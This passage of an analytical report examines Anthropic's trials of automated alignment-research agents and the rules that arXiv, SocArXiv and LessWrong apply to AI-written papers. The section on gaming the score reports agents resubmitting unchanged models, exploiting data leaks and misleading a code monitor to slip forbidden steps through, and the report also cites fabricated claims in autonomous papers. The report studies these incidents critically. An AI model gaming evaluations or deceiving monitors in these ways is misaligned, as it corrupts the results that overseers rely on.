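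According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in nearly all comparisons under Petri, a tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior. When the agents optimized for just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. An alignment paper that reports progress on a single honesty test is therefore weak evidence that the model became more honest.

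These checks are more convincing than those in the April trial because the researchers did not use the Petri results to choose methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, and other Claude models had proposed the methods and checked them for cheating. If Claude models share a mistake about what counts as honest behavior, Petri would probably not reveal it.

The methods also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with the samples it used, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the revised version of the report, explains in an appendix that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops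 could be chance, but if the methods had no effect and the cases were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be only about one in a thousand. The true chance is somewhat higher because several cases shared a model and all used the same prompts, but the methods probably still caused the decline.

The revision made several claims more cautious. The title now limits the result to "well-characterized" failures. The first version said the chosen methods preserved general capability, while the revision says they "largely" did. The revision no longer calls the benchmarks objective. These changes are improvements, but people who read or cited the August text may not know about them.

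The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That figure overstates the agent's efficiency, because the agent optimized for the same ten behaviors that the test measured, while production training has to cover many others.

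### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, the August trial compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write down a method, and together they submitted 30 methods. Anthropic's researchers implemented these and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

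The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents tried around 150 methods per failure, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' result. For example, if scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best score among 150 equally good methods will be about eight points too high.

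The headline numbers make the difference between agents and people look larger. For deception, a chart in Anthropic's summary shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%. The 85% averages the agents' best results over several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. The same summary says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best person closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

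That person and the agents also had much the same idea. Both methods used the model's own honest answers as examples to train it to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. The agents' advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from refining the idea through repeated testing. This is still valuable, especially since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to guide them, but they had all begun by reading published research. In a single test on sycophancy, removing that literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. If the literature fills up with unreliable papers, agents like these could perform worse.

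Agents that run on the same model also tend to have the same ideas. In the April trial, agents without separate starting points soon settled on a few similar methods and made less progress. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. The agents wrote a short paper for each of their 1,601 methods, but anyone who treated those papers as independent judgments about what works would badly overestimate the evidence.

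### Gaming the score

In the April trial, the agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data that gave away the answers, repeated the same training many times and kept the luckiest result, and used feedback from the scoring server to work out some of the test answers. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove exploitable patterns beforehand but had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the researchers detected the tricks and disqualified the entries.

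On math and code, some methods that relied on shortcuts also did well on harder questions that the researchers had set aside for testing, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

The August trial had stricter controls. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for every method before it ran, and the researchers later had Claude search the agents' full records for cheating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports 39 confirmed cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden step past the monitor with a misleading description. Some cases fell into more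 than one group. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

The true rate could be higher, because a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may overlook the same things. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Claude's written reasoning still tends to reveal when it intends to cheat, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. Most of the cases also resemble things human researchers do, such as running an experiment five times and reporting the best run, which a reader of the finished paper usually can't detect.

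### Overstated and faked work

The 2.4% is a rate of rule-breaking during experiments, and is weak evidence of how often agents exaggerate when they write up their work. The August trial gave them few opportunities to exaggerate. Each agent had to write its short paper before training the model, so the paper contained a method but no results. The system locked the text and added the score later, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before collecting data. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Writing the paper first is a good safeguard, but it means the trial doesn't show how accurately the agents would have described their results in a normal paper.

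Some evidence comes from systems that write complete papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in the accepted work. In the FARS trial, reviewers recorded integrity violations in 28% of the papers. The first result comes from older models, according to the survey, and the FARS figure describes one system as a whole, so neither is a reliable rate for the leading models of late 2026.

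A current rate should be easier to measure for agents than for people. An agent's log can record every failed experiment and abandoned idea, which human researchers rarely publish. Researchers could ask agents to write full reports on finished projects, then check each claim against the log. Readers could also see from the log how many attempts came before a reported success.

### The Liz Lemma papers

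Agents can also write theoretical alignment papers, which have no benchmark to run. In *The Abductive Frontier*, dhealy describes Liz Lemma, a system that reads existing papers and writes new ones in response. Given one paper on auctioning sponsored questions in chatbots and another on contracts and AI alignment, it wrote four complete papers in about 30 minutes on how advertising could distort a chatbot's behavior. Within a few days it had written around 200 papers in economics, machine learning and mathematics. It also wrote at least 18 in response to well-known alignment papers.

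The system reviews its own papers and posts the scores next to them. None of the scores reached 70. dhealy takes the lower scores for mathematics as a sign that the reviews are sound, on the premise that language models are worse at mathematics than at economics or computer science. But the scores might be lower for other reasons, such as a harsher style of reviewing in mathematics. The premise also looks out of date, given how well newer models do on hard calculations in theoretical physics.

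One of the first four papers, *Query Steering in Agentic Search*, shows what a reader would have to check. It considers a chatbot that searches the web for a user and can send either of two queries. One would give the user better information, and the other would bring in more advertising revenue. According to the paper's main result, the "steering threshold", the chatbot chooses the more lucrative query when

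ΔV ≤ wΔB.

Here ΔV is how much more the informative query is worth to the user, ΔB is how much more revenue the lucrative one brings in, and w is the weight the chatbot gives to revenue. If the informative query is worth six cents more to the user and the lucrative one earns four cents more, the chatbot steers the user when w is at least 1.5.

The algebra takes a minute to check. Suppose the chatbot chooses whichever query has the higher total of user value plus w times revenue. It then chooses the lucrative one if

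V(lucrative) + wB(lucrative) ≥ V(informative) + wB(informative),

and rearranging the terms gives the threshold. Strictly, ΔV must also be above zero, since a user whom the lucrative query serves better has lost nothing.

Finding out whether the formula describes a real chatbot is much harder. Developers may never set a value for w, and training could produce a tendency to favor revenue that varies from topic to topic. A reader could test the formula by observing the chatbot's choices, since w must be at least ΔV/ΔB whenever it picks the lucrative query and at most ΔV/ΔB whenever it picks the informative one. If its choices about travel imply a w above 2 and its choices about medicine imply one below 1, no single w explains both. But this test requires expressing an answer's value to the user in cents. A reader would also want to know whether users who get worse answers eventually leave,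 since that would reduce the revenue from steering.

The reader would then have to decide whether the result is new or useful. Any system that weighs two goals against each other follows a rule of this form, so the formula adds little. Its one interesting consequence is that no single case of steering can make the user worse off by more than wΔB. If w is small, an auditor who looks only for seriously bad answers could miss steering even if it happened millions of times.

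The system's author admits that the papers have flaws, including assumptions that don't hold and conclusions that don't follow. The argument for producing them anyway is that each has some positive expected value and covers a question that people might never get to. dhealy supposes that a Liz Lemma paper is worth 20% as much as a human one and values the whole collection at about 20 human papers, but 200 papers at 20% each would be worth 40.

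Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the papers take to check. Suppose one in five is as good as a human paper and the rest are worthless. If each paper takes three hours to check, a reader needs 600 hours to check all 200 and find the 40 good ones, or 15 hours per good paper. That is much less time than it takes to write one. If each paper takes a 40-hour week to check, the figure rises to about 200 hours, and many researchers would rather write their own.

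Adding up the papers' values also assumes that their contributions are distinct. Of the 18 alignment papers, four have "overlap" in their titles, meaning how well training data covers the situations that matter, and five have some form of "audit". Papers on the same theme from the same system may well share ideas and mistakes.

The author suggests that voters could select the most promising papers and a committee could approve revised versions, with people involved for now. Most readers would no longer have to sort through the papers, but the voters would. Like other unchecked papers, these are much more useful to someone who wants ideas than to someone who might cite one as an established result.

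### Research without a fixed metric

Anthropic's trials are strong evidence that agents can improve a score that people have defined in advance, at least when each attempt is quick and cheap. They provide little evidence about open-ended judgment, because people had already made most of the decisions that required it. In August, the researchers chose which failures to study and which models to improve. For each benchmark, they read roughly 25 examples and 25 model answers to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behavior. Anthropic says that the April problem was unusually well suited to automation, and that the result does not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

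Many alignment problems lack a suitable benchmark. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives as examples failures that are new or very rare and failures that might appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent can't try 150 methods in two days if a single test takes a week.

Wen and colleagues suggest that running many cheap experiments may make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising. Their results support this where a program can score each idea. But more experiments can't show whether the score measures the right thing, because any flaw in the benchmark affects all of them. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of undetected error. Wen and colleagues also expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, which would make human judgment more important in the near term.

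The best evidence on open-ended work is older and comes from outside alignment. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the projects, the advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers preferred the projects based on human ideas. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the survey found no later results, so current agents might do better. A similar study in alignment could give agents and people a problem with no benchmark, have the same team carry out both sets of ideas, and ask experts to judge the finished work without knowing who proposed each idea.

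## Rules at arXiv and other preprint servers

Many machine-learning papers appear on arXiv before any conference has reviewed them, and some never go to a conference. For those papers, arXiv's moderators are the only people who can stop a worthless manuscript before it reaches readers. Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv tightened its rules four times, largely because of AI-written submissions. The first change restricted certain types of paper, and the later ones restricted authors based on their standing, proof of carelessness and how often they submit.

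### How arXiv moderation works

A new arXiv author first needs an endorsement, which is meant to confirm that the author belongs to the research community. Software then screens each submission. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and a quality-assurance tool or a moderator can hold a paper for closer review. The moderators, who are volunteers with the highest degree in their field, check that a paper is in the right category and meets arXiv's standards of scholarship and interest.

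arXiv stresses that this is not peer review. Moderators give authors no feedback, and nobody expects them to check a proof or rerun an experiment. But they can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, needs a lot of revision, or contains no original research, such as a research proposal. Authors may use language models if they report any significant use and take responsibility for everything in the paper. They can appeal a rejection, though arXiv sometimes wants a journal to accept the paper first.

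In practice, moderators decide quickly. Singh (2025), writing for the research institute Data & Society, interviewed arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, who calls the process "career review". A moderator who skims 10 to 15 abstracts a day can usually tell whether an author knows the field. For example, someone who claims that Einstein was wrong without showing any awareness of why that is improbable evidently doesn't know the field.

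Language models make this quick look much less informative because they can imitate a field's vocabulary, citations and layout. Ginsparg told Singh that an abstract and even single paragraphs may look reasonable, and that the gaps appear only when someone tries to follow the logic. Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicize a "new theory of the universe". In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

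The workload has also grown. In 2023 arXiv had 205 moderators and received about 17,400 submissions a month, or 85 per moderator. With the same number of moderators, September 2026 would have brought 197 submissions per moderator. Boboris reports that September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, while arXiv had about 30,000 in all of 2023. If arXiv counted tickets the same way in both years, they rose from about one per seven submissions to more than one per five.

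### Peer review for reviews and position papers

On October 31, 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission to arXiv. The announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), calls this an updated moderation practice. 404 Media reported that arXiv regarded the change mostly as stricter enforcement of old rules. arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles, and that language models had made papers without new results especially quick to write.

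A rule based on the type of paper is easy to apply, since a moderator can often recognize a survey from its title, and it relies on work that referees already do. But it doesn't cover AI-written research papers, which far outnumber AI-written reviews by Elazar and Antoniak's count. It also excludes good surveys along with bad ones until a referee has read them, and an author may be able to get around it by adding a small experiment to a survey and calling the result research.

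The acceptance that arXiv requires is hard to get for a position paper. The NeurIPS position track accepted about 8% of the papers it fully considered in 2025. Acceptance at a workshop, where review is lighter, is unlikely to be enough, since the rule specifies a journal or conference. Some universities let their authors post such papers in a university repository instead. Stanford, for example, invites its authors to use the Stanford Digital Repository, which gives each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. Independent researchers can get a DOI from a general repository such as Zenodo. But papers posted in these repositories don't appear in arXiv's daily listings, which many AI researchers follow.

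### Tighter endorsement

Until January 2026, an email address from a research institution was usually enough for a first submission. Singh calls these addresses an unreliable signal, since alumni and hospital staff have them too, and chatbots had begun advising newcomers to use one. Ginsparg said that the rise in rejections since 2023 came mainly from new submitters. Gault reports that on January 21, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author.

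Some newcomers don't have to find an endorser. Under the mathematics section's rules (*Math Endorsement*), an author may get an automatic endorsement with an institutional email address and a "claimed" paper, meaning one that a co-author submitted earlier. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor therefore has little trouble, but an independent researcher with the same publication still needs an endorser.

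The rule moves some of the moderators' work to established authors. Monperrus, a researcher, gets many requests for endorsement and says generative AI has increased them. He has written a three-step protocol for answering them. The first step requires a verified LinkedIn profile, which helps to establish that the person is real, but a real person can still submit a paper that nobody has read. The rule also doesn't stop an author with a long record from starting to mass-produce papers.

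The endorsement system mostly burdens newcomers without contacts. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that it has a "disparate impact", meaning that it puts some groups at an unfair disadvantage. The researcher says they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and that arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. The letter gives only one side of the dispute. It proposes a provisional route with review inside arXiv. This would return some of the endorsers' work to arXiv, but arXiv might be able to handle a small quota. Two hundred provisional papers a month would have added only 0.5% to September's submissions.

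### The one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their papers contained unchecked output from a language model. The ban rests on the principle, quoted by 404 Media, that authors are responsible for any errors, plagiarism or misleading content that an AI tool adds to their work. A ban requires "incontrovertible" evidence. Dietterich's examples were invented references and leftover remarks from the model. Times Higher Education quotes one such remark, a note that the data in a table is illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers.

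The ban should rarely hit a careful author because it requires this kind of proof. A leftover instruction is equally strong evidence whatever the author's first language is, while a detector's score is not always. But the ban catches only people who didn't read their own papers. An author who deletes the model's remarks and checks that every reference exists can still post invented results.

Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable venue before posting it. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement. arXiv requires only some of them to submit peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such papers. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to put their names on the paper. When a paper lists a collaboration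 of thousands, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration, which may not have known about the submission. Sigurðsson mentioned several cases in which a member posted a manuscript without clearance or an outsider added the collaboration's name to one.

Reese Richardson, the research-integrity specialist, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. Richardson told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on the server every year, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv took up 3,000 cases a year at two hours each, the work would take 6,000 hours, or more than three full-time jobs, at an organization that had 21 staff in 2023. Richardson argues that authors have little reason to change their habits if arXiv pursues only a few cases.

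Even a small risk of a ban may deter authors who depend on arXiv. If checking the references takes an hour and a year's ban is as bad for an author as losing 200 hours of work, checking is worthwhile whenever a careless paper has more than a 0.5% chance of leading to a ban. A paper mill has less to lose, although the endorsement rule makes it harder for a banned author to return under a new name. Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban because research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. But deterrence also depends on how likely authors think a ban is, and arXiv does not seem to have published the number of bans.

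arXiv's detection tools need constant work too. Sigurðsson says that there are plenty of possible tools, and that the difficulty is testing them and putting them into use before they go out of date. AI systems change, and users react to whatever arXiv does.

### The monthly cap

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month. An earlier limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024, as 闻乐 (2026) explains for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Rejected papers count toward the monthly cap because moderators have already spent time on them, but papers withdrawn by their authors before arXiv announces them do not. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week, which applies after the fifth version.

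arXiv's reasoning, in Boboris's announcement, is that there used to be an obvious practical limit on how many papers anyone could write, and moderators restricted the few people who were far above it. AI has made that limit unclear. The cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich says that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time, so that other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv has also seen more thin papers on narrow questions and more "salami" papers, in which authors divide one study into several.

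The cap is a serious obstacle to automated research systems. One person would need almost seven years to submit the 166 papers from the FARS trial. The cap is much looser for a team because it counts only the person who submits. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting, which would let five co-authors post 120 papers a year. The cap also has no effect on someone who submits a single bad paper.

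Avasthi makes the fullest case against the cap, arguing that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people are doing. Researchers who use AI well and work quickly reach the limit first. Avasthi also argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, the remedy should apply to them. The cap also covers a lab that finishes three papers after two years' work and a student posting thesis chapters, while a paper mill can get around it by rotating its submitters.

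The first point is weaker than it sounds, because moderators' time limits the flow of papers with or without a cap. If moderators can handle 35,000 papers a month and 40,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 5,000 papers and the wait by about four days each month. Everyone then waits, including people who submit one paper a year, whereas a cap shifts most of the waiting to people who submit often. The lab with three papers can have a second member submit the third, or hold it until the next month. This is a real but fairly small inconvenience before a conference deadline.

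Avasthi's objection to the cap on rejected papers is stronger. An author who could lose a place in the queue will be more reluctant to submit something unusual, and arXiv's request for complete, polished papers adds to the pressure. Avasthi wants preprint servers to welcome null results, dead ends and small additions to other people's work. Those are valuable when somebody reads them, and a failed replication may take only two pages to report. But arXiv's moderators have to tell them apart from thin papers with no real research behind them, which can look much the same.

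Instead of a cap, Avasthi proposes that servers quickly post papers that link to raw data, code and version histories, and hold others for closer review. Honest experimenters produce these records anyway, and they are harder to fake for many papers at once. The proposal suits experiments much better than theory, since a conceptual argument may produce no records except drafts.

### SocArXiv and engrXiv

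SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, restricted papers by subject instead. In November 2025 it stopped accepting papers about AI models and the future of AI, and for about three months it made exceptions only for some empirical studies of AI in society. Cohen, its director, says the pause was meant to relieve moderators, encourage AI-oriented authors to go elsewhere, and give the server time to write a policy.

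SocArXiv's pause was a crude way to reduce AI-written text, since it held up careful studies of language models while still letting a sociologist submit a generated paper on housing. But it was quick to apply, and SocArXiv had few alternatives because it had no technical means of identifying AI-written papers. It also had no software to send papers to moderators by subject, so every moderator looked at every paper.

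Under the policy that followed, moderators rely on their own judgment. Cohen says that they will not defer to automated systems or enter an arms race with the people who run them, and that SocArXiv does not promise an "algorithmically pure" policy. Papers produced by language models can go to aiXiv, a server that accepts them. Unlike a rule about types or rates, human judgment can take account of an argument's substance. But two moderators may disagree about the same paper, and judging substance takes careful reading, as Ginsparg's account of fluent manuscripts suggests. A small server may manage that, but arXiv would struggle to do it for 40,000 papers a month.

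Submissions have also risen at smaller servers. The engineering server engrXiv posted nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, up from about 640 in 2024 (engrXiv, 2025). It attributes the rise partly to being better known and partly to AI-generated spam, which became coherent enough to pass a casual glance around mid-2025. If arXiv's rules turn authors away, some of their papers will presumably go to servers like engrXiv, which have fewer people to read them.

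### Effects so far

No server seems to have published a study of how its rules affected volume, delay or quality. The only public numbers are submission totals, which show no obvious effect, though they might have grown faster without the rules. arXiv's September submissions grew by about 26% from 2024 to 2025 and by about 55% from 2025 to 2026, the year in which the first three rules took effect. In October 2026, the first month of the cap, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. That was 4.4% more than in September, close to the average monthly growth of the previous year.

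Submission totals are also a poor measure of what readers see, because they include papers that arXiv rejects. CERN Courier reports that by July 2026 the rejection rate had risen and the number of papers held for review had risen faster. This could mean that moderators were catching more bad papers, more bad papers were arriving, or both. The only evidence on delays is Dietterich's remark about days or weeks, which describes delays before the cap.

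Better evidence should be fairly easy to get. The 2025 rule on reviews covered only computer science, so researchers could compare the number of unrefereed reviews there with the number in statistics or physics, before and after October 2025. They would have to check whether authors had moved their surveys to another category or relabeled them as research. To assess the ban, they could compare the share of new papers with invented references before and after May 2026. arXiv could also report how many people who reached the cap had earlier papers rejected, which would show whether the cap mainly affects careless authors or productive ones.

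### What the rules mean for alignment

Much alignment work is conceptual, and it is unclear whether the rule on position papers covers it. The paper by Bowkis and colleagues on automated alignment is mostly argument, and a moderator could reasonably call it either research or a position paper. The classification would determine whether such a paper appeared within days or after months of peer review. Work on AI governance is probably at greater risk of delay, because so many papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category are reviews or position papers. Surveys of alignment will also appear later, although readers may lose little if new surveys mostly repeat old ones.

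The endorsement rule and the cap can reinforce each other. A newcomer in a fellowship program can usually ask a mentor to endorse them or submit the paper for them, options that someone working alone doesn't have. But submitting the paper uses one of the mentor's two submissions for the month, so a mentor with six fellows who all finish in the same month would need three months to submit their papers. Endorsing the fellows avoids this delay, so mentors now have a practical reason to do it early.

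Neither rule will have much effect on large AI companies, since they employ many people with a record on arXiv and can publish on their own websites. The ban could affect them more. If one of 40 co-authors adds an invented reference, arXiv can hold all 40 responsible, and the known exception is for collaborations of thousands of people. Reference-checking programs often fail to find forum posts and system cards, so a human needs to confirm any apparent fabrication before arXiv bans anyone.

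The greatest loss may be work that disagrees with accepted results. In Kuhle's model, an unrefereed server preserves such work. An unknown author's short paper reporting a failure to reproduce a well-known safety result now needs an endorser's approval, and a moderator may consider it too thin. The author can still post it on a forum, where alignment researchers may well read it, but literature tools that search only databases of papers would miss it, and so would an AI agent that relied on them.

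## Rules on LessWrong and the EA Forum

Alignment work that arXiv would reject can still appear on a forum. LessWrong and the EA Forum both carry such work and have detailed rules on AI-written text. People interested in effective altruism use the EA Forum to discuss AI safety along with subjects such as global health and animal welfare. LessWrong rejects posts that contain much unlabeled AI text, while the EA Forum publishes them and adds a label.

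### How the forums sort posts

Readers on both forums vote posts up or down. The total, called karma, affects how visible a post is, and moderators can keep a weak or off-topic post off the front page. LessWrong's moderators also review a new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Once they approve a user, their later posts normally appear immediately. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators put what they reject in a public log, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check their judgment.

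Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, but a member or moderator can promote a LessWrong post to it. A newcomer's alignment post therefore usually has to get past LessWrong's moderators before it can reach the Alignment Forum.

In *Raemon's Shortform*, the LessWrong moderator Raemon estimated in 2025 that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting AI-written accounts of having awakened something in a chatbot. Another moderator, RobertM, counted about eight a day for the latest month, up from less than one. The whole queue was about 30 new users each morning, and Raemon guessed that the team rejected more than three quarters of them for AI-written text. Chatbots were probably sending some of these people to LessWrong. When a user asked several chatbots where to publish such material, all of them suggested the site.

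Eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer awakenings and more submissions that looked like alignment research. Typically the author had spent months working with ChatGPT on experiments that removed or altered part of a language model's internal activity. The write-ups sounded plausible but seldom explained why the result should be interesting. In a couple of cases the moderators disagreed about whether the work was legitimate.

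### LessWrong's rules in 2025 and 2026

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time authors from submitting any AI text. Established users could use a model to help write a post if they added significant value, checked every fact and vouched for the whole post. They were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid a chatbot's typical style. They could also include unedited AI text in a labeled section that readers had to click to open, as long as the post made sense without it.

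The policy resembles one the writer Gwern suggested earlier in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. Gwern doesn't object to AI as such, but points out that any reader can ask a chatbot a question, so someone who pastes in the answer adds nothing unless they have checked it, corrected it or chosen it over worse ones. Gwern's rule is that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. The one-minute guideline is meant to restore some of the effort that used to discourage weak papers, although moderators can't see how long anyone spent.

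The 2025 rules on AI agents are still in force. An agent may help write a post only if a person with an existing account puts substantial thought into it and vouches for the result, so Liz Lemma could not post its alignment papers there by itself. The one exception is that an agent may post alone, even against someone's wishes, if it has information that is not widely known and has good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

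In March 2026 the moderators replaced the rules for human authors. They admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that forbidding chatbot style had in practice meant forbidding AI writing, and that they had enforced this "very inconsistently" on established users. The new rules define "LLM output" by how the text came about:

| Counts as LLM output | Does not count |
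|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote | Human text that a model edited lightly |
| Text that a model wrote and a person then edited | Facts and arguments found with a model's help, in the author's own words |
| Human text that a model edited substantially | Code |

Authors must put LLM output in a special block that names the model. A detector scans the rest of the post, and the site automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold. This check used to apply only to new users, but the moderators have extended it to established users and lowered the threshold. A new user's post that is mostly labeled blocks will probably still be rejected. Established users may try such posts, but the moderators expect to stop the practice if readers dislike the results.

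One moderator described the new policy as almost strictly more permissive than the old one. That is a fair description of the text, since established users may now put AI writing in the main body of a post. But in practice, the new policy is much stricter for established users who had been ignoring the old rules.

The blocks, which use a slightly different font, confused some readers. The announcement included one that Claude wrote as a demonstration, and several readers thought Claude had written only the first paragraph of that block. One almost complained that the announcement broke its own rule. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and designed the block, wanted it to be subtle. He argued that a curious reader could find out within seconds who wrote a passage, and that a more obtrusive block would discourage authors from using it.

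### Posts as testimony

The moderators' main argument comes from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen argues that when people exchange words, they care about the mind behind the words and want to engage with what that person believes and why. On this view, language models as of 2025 had no such mental elements behind their text, so it can't do the job of human writing, and nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

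LessWrong's moderators consider it a sufficient objection to AI-written text that the named author didn't write it, and they didn't adopt the claim about machine minds. *New LessWrong Editor!* compares such text with plagiarism, which is bad partly because it misleads readers about what the author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim gives a poor answer by saying they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident.

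The same reasoning covers heavy editing. A model that polishes a draft may add qualifiers or swap words in ways that change the meaning, and authors tend to miss these changes because they skim chatbot prose. Habryka argued in another thread that the words that make prose smooth also carry information. Authors use "so" rather than "and" to show how claims are connected, and "may" rather than "will" to show how sure they are. A model that turns notes into paragraphs has to make those choices itself.

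Raemon's somewhat different reason is that people who post something implicitly vouch that each statement is interesting enough to belong in the discussion, whether or not it is their own opinion. A model can add accurate sentences that nobody has judged worth including.

AI writing in a post matters more when readers rely on the author's judgment. Readers can check a proof without knowing what its author believes. But when a researcher writes that she read 200 answers from a model and that most of them looked like real deception, readers are relying on her judgment. If a language model changed "some" to "most", they have been misled about the evidence. Alignment posts contain many statements that depend on the author's judgment, including forecasts and guesses about which research directions will work.

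Critics pointed out that human authors also publish sentences they would not defend later. Another commenter agreed but thought the problem was much worse with AI text. Nobody offered a measurement, though in principle it would be easy to get one by asking authors a month later how confident they are in particular sentences from their posts, some written by them and some by a model.

The rule also does not prevent copied conclusions, which cause the harm in Kuhle's model, so a forum could enforce it perfectly and still fill up with opinions from one language model. It does not catch errors from AI-assisted research either. The moderators had prominently featured a post on solar storms whose author had used language models in the research. A commenter, Jeffrey Heninger, later showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post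 then conceded that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought that its main point held and that most complaints about the use of AI were mistaken.

### Neel Nanda's posts

The most awkward case for the moderators came from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor!*, he wrote that he often dictates a full draft and gives the recording to Gemini, with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice. He then edits the result until he is happy with it. He listed four well-received posts written with substantial AI help, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He said that if he had been required to label them as AI-written, he would have broken the rule or posted them on a personal blog.

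Nanda thought readers would take a labeled block as a sign of "slop", and he preferred a tag showing how much AI had contributed to the whole post. A moderator objected that a tag saying "50% AI-written" would not preserve testimony, because posts often contain phrases such as "I was surprised by X" and readers would not know which of them described something the author had felt. Nanda then offered to state that he stood by a post as much as if he had written every word. The reply was that this is roughly the right standard, but that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they meet it. New users misjudge this most often, but the moderators had also seen many users with high karma do so.

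They nevertheless cleared all four of Nanda's posts. Habryka said he had not been thinking of dictation when he considered the policy, and that light editing of a transcript needed no label. The posts had also scored 0.0 on the site's detector. He suggested that authors with borderline cases message the moderators for a second opinion before publishing. Nanda said he would be reasonably happy if the rule covered text "written or dictated by a human", because the published definition still appeared to include his method.

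The outcome was sensible, but it showed that moderators don't enforce the rule quite as they wrote it. The definition depends on how an author produced the text, but moderators can see only a detector score and their own impression of the prose. An author who takes the definition literally may label a post that would have passed without a label, while a less scrupulous author deletes the telltale phrases and leaves the post unlabeled. One critic of the policy argued that the rule would therefore shift the forum toward people who ignore it.

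Some evidence supports the claim that authors misjudge AI text. Another user in the same thread said he had written two thirds of a long series by having Claude clean up his dictation, and could see no loss of quality. He later reported that the transcripts were "basically useless" and that he was rewriting almost every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed his dictation, which had left out explanations that other readers would need. On Raemon's page, a user called Dagon argued that moderators should judge quality and ignore who wrote the words. He illustrated this with a version of his own comment that Claude had written in about a tenth of the time. Raemon found it empty, and Dagon agreed after reading it more carefully. He concluded that AI text looks good enough at first glance for its author to forget to criticize it.

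These are only two cases, and the moderators' wider experience is biased. A commenter said he had never noticed writing with heavy AI involvement that was done well, but readers probably won't notice the AI involvement when it is done well. They didn't notice it in Nanda's four posts until he mentioned them.

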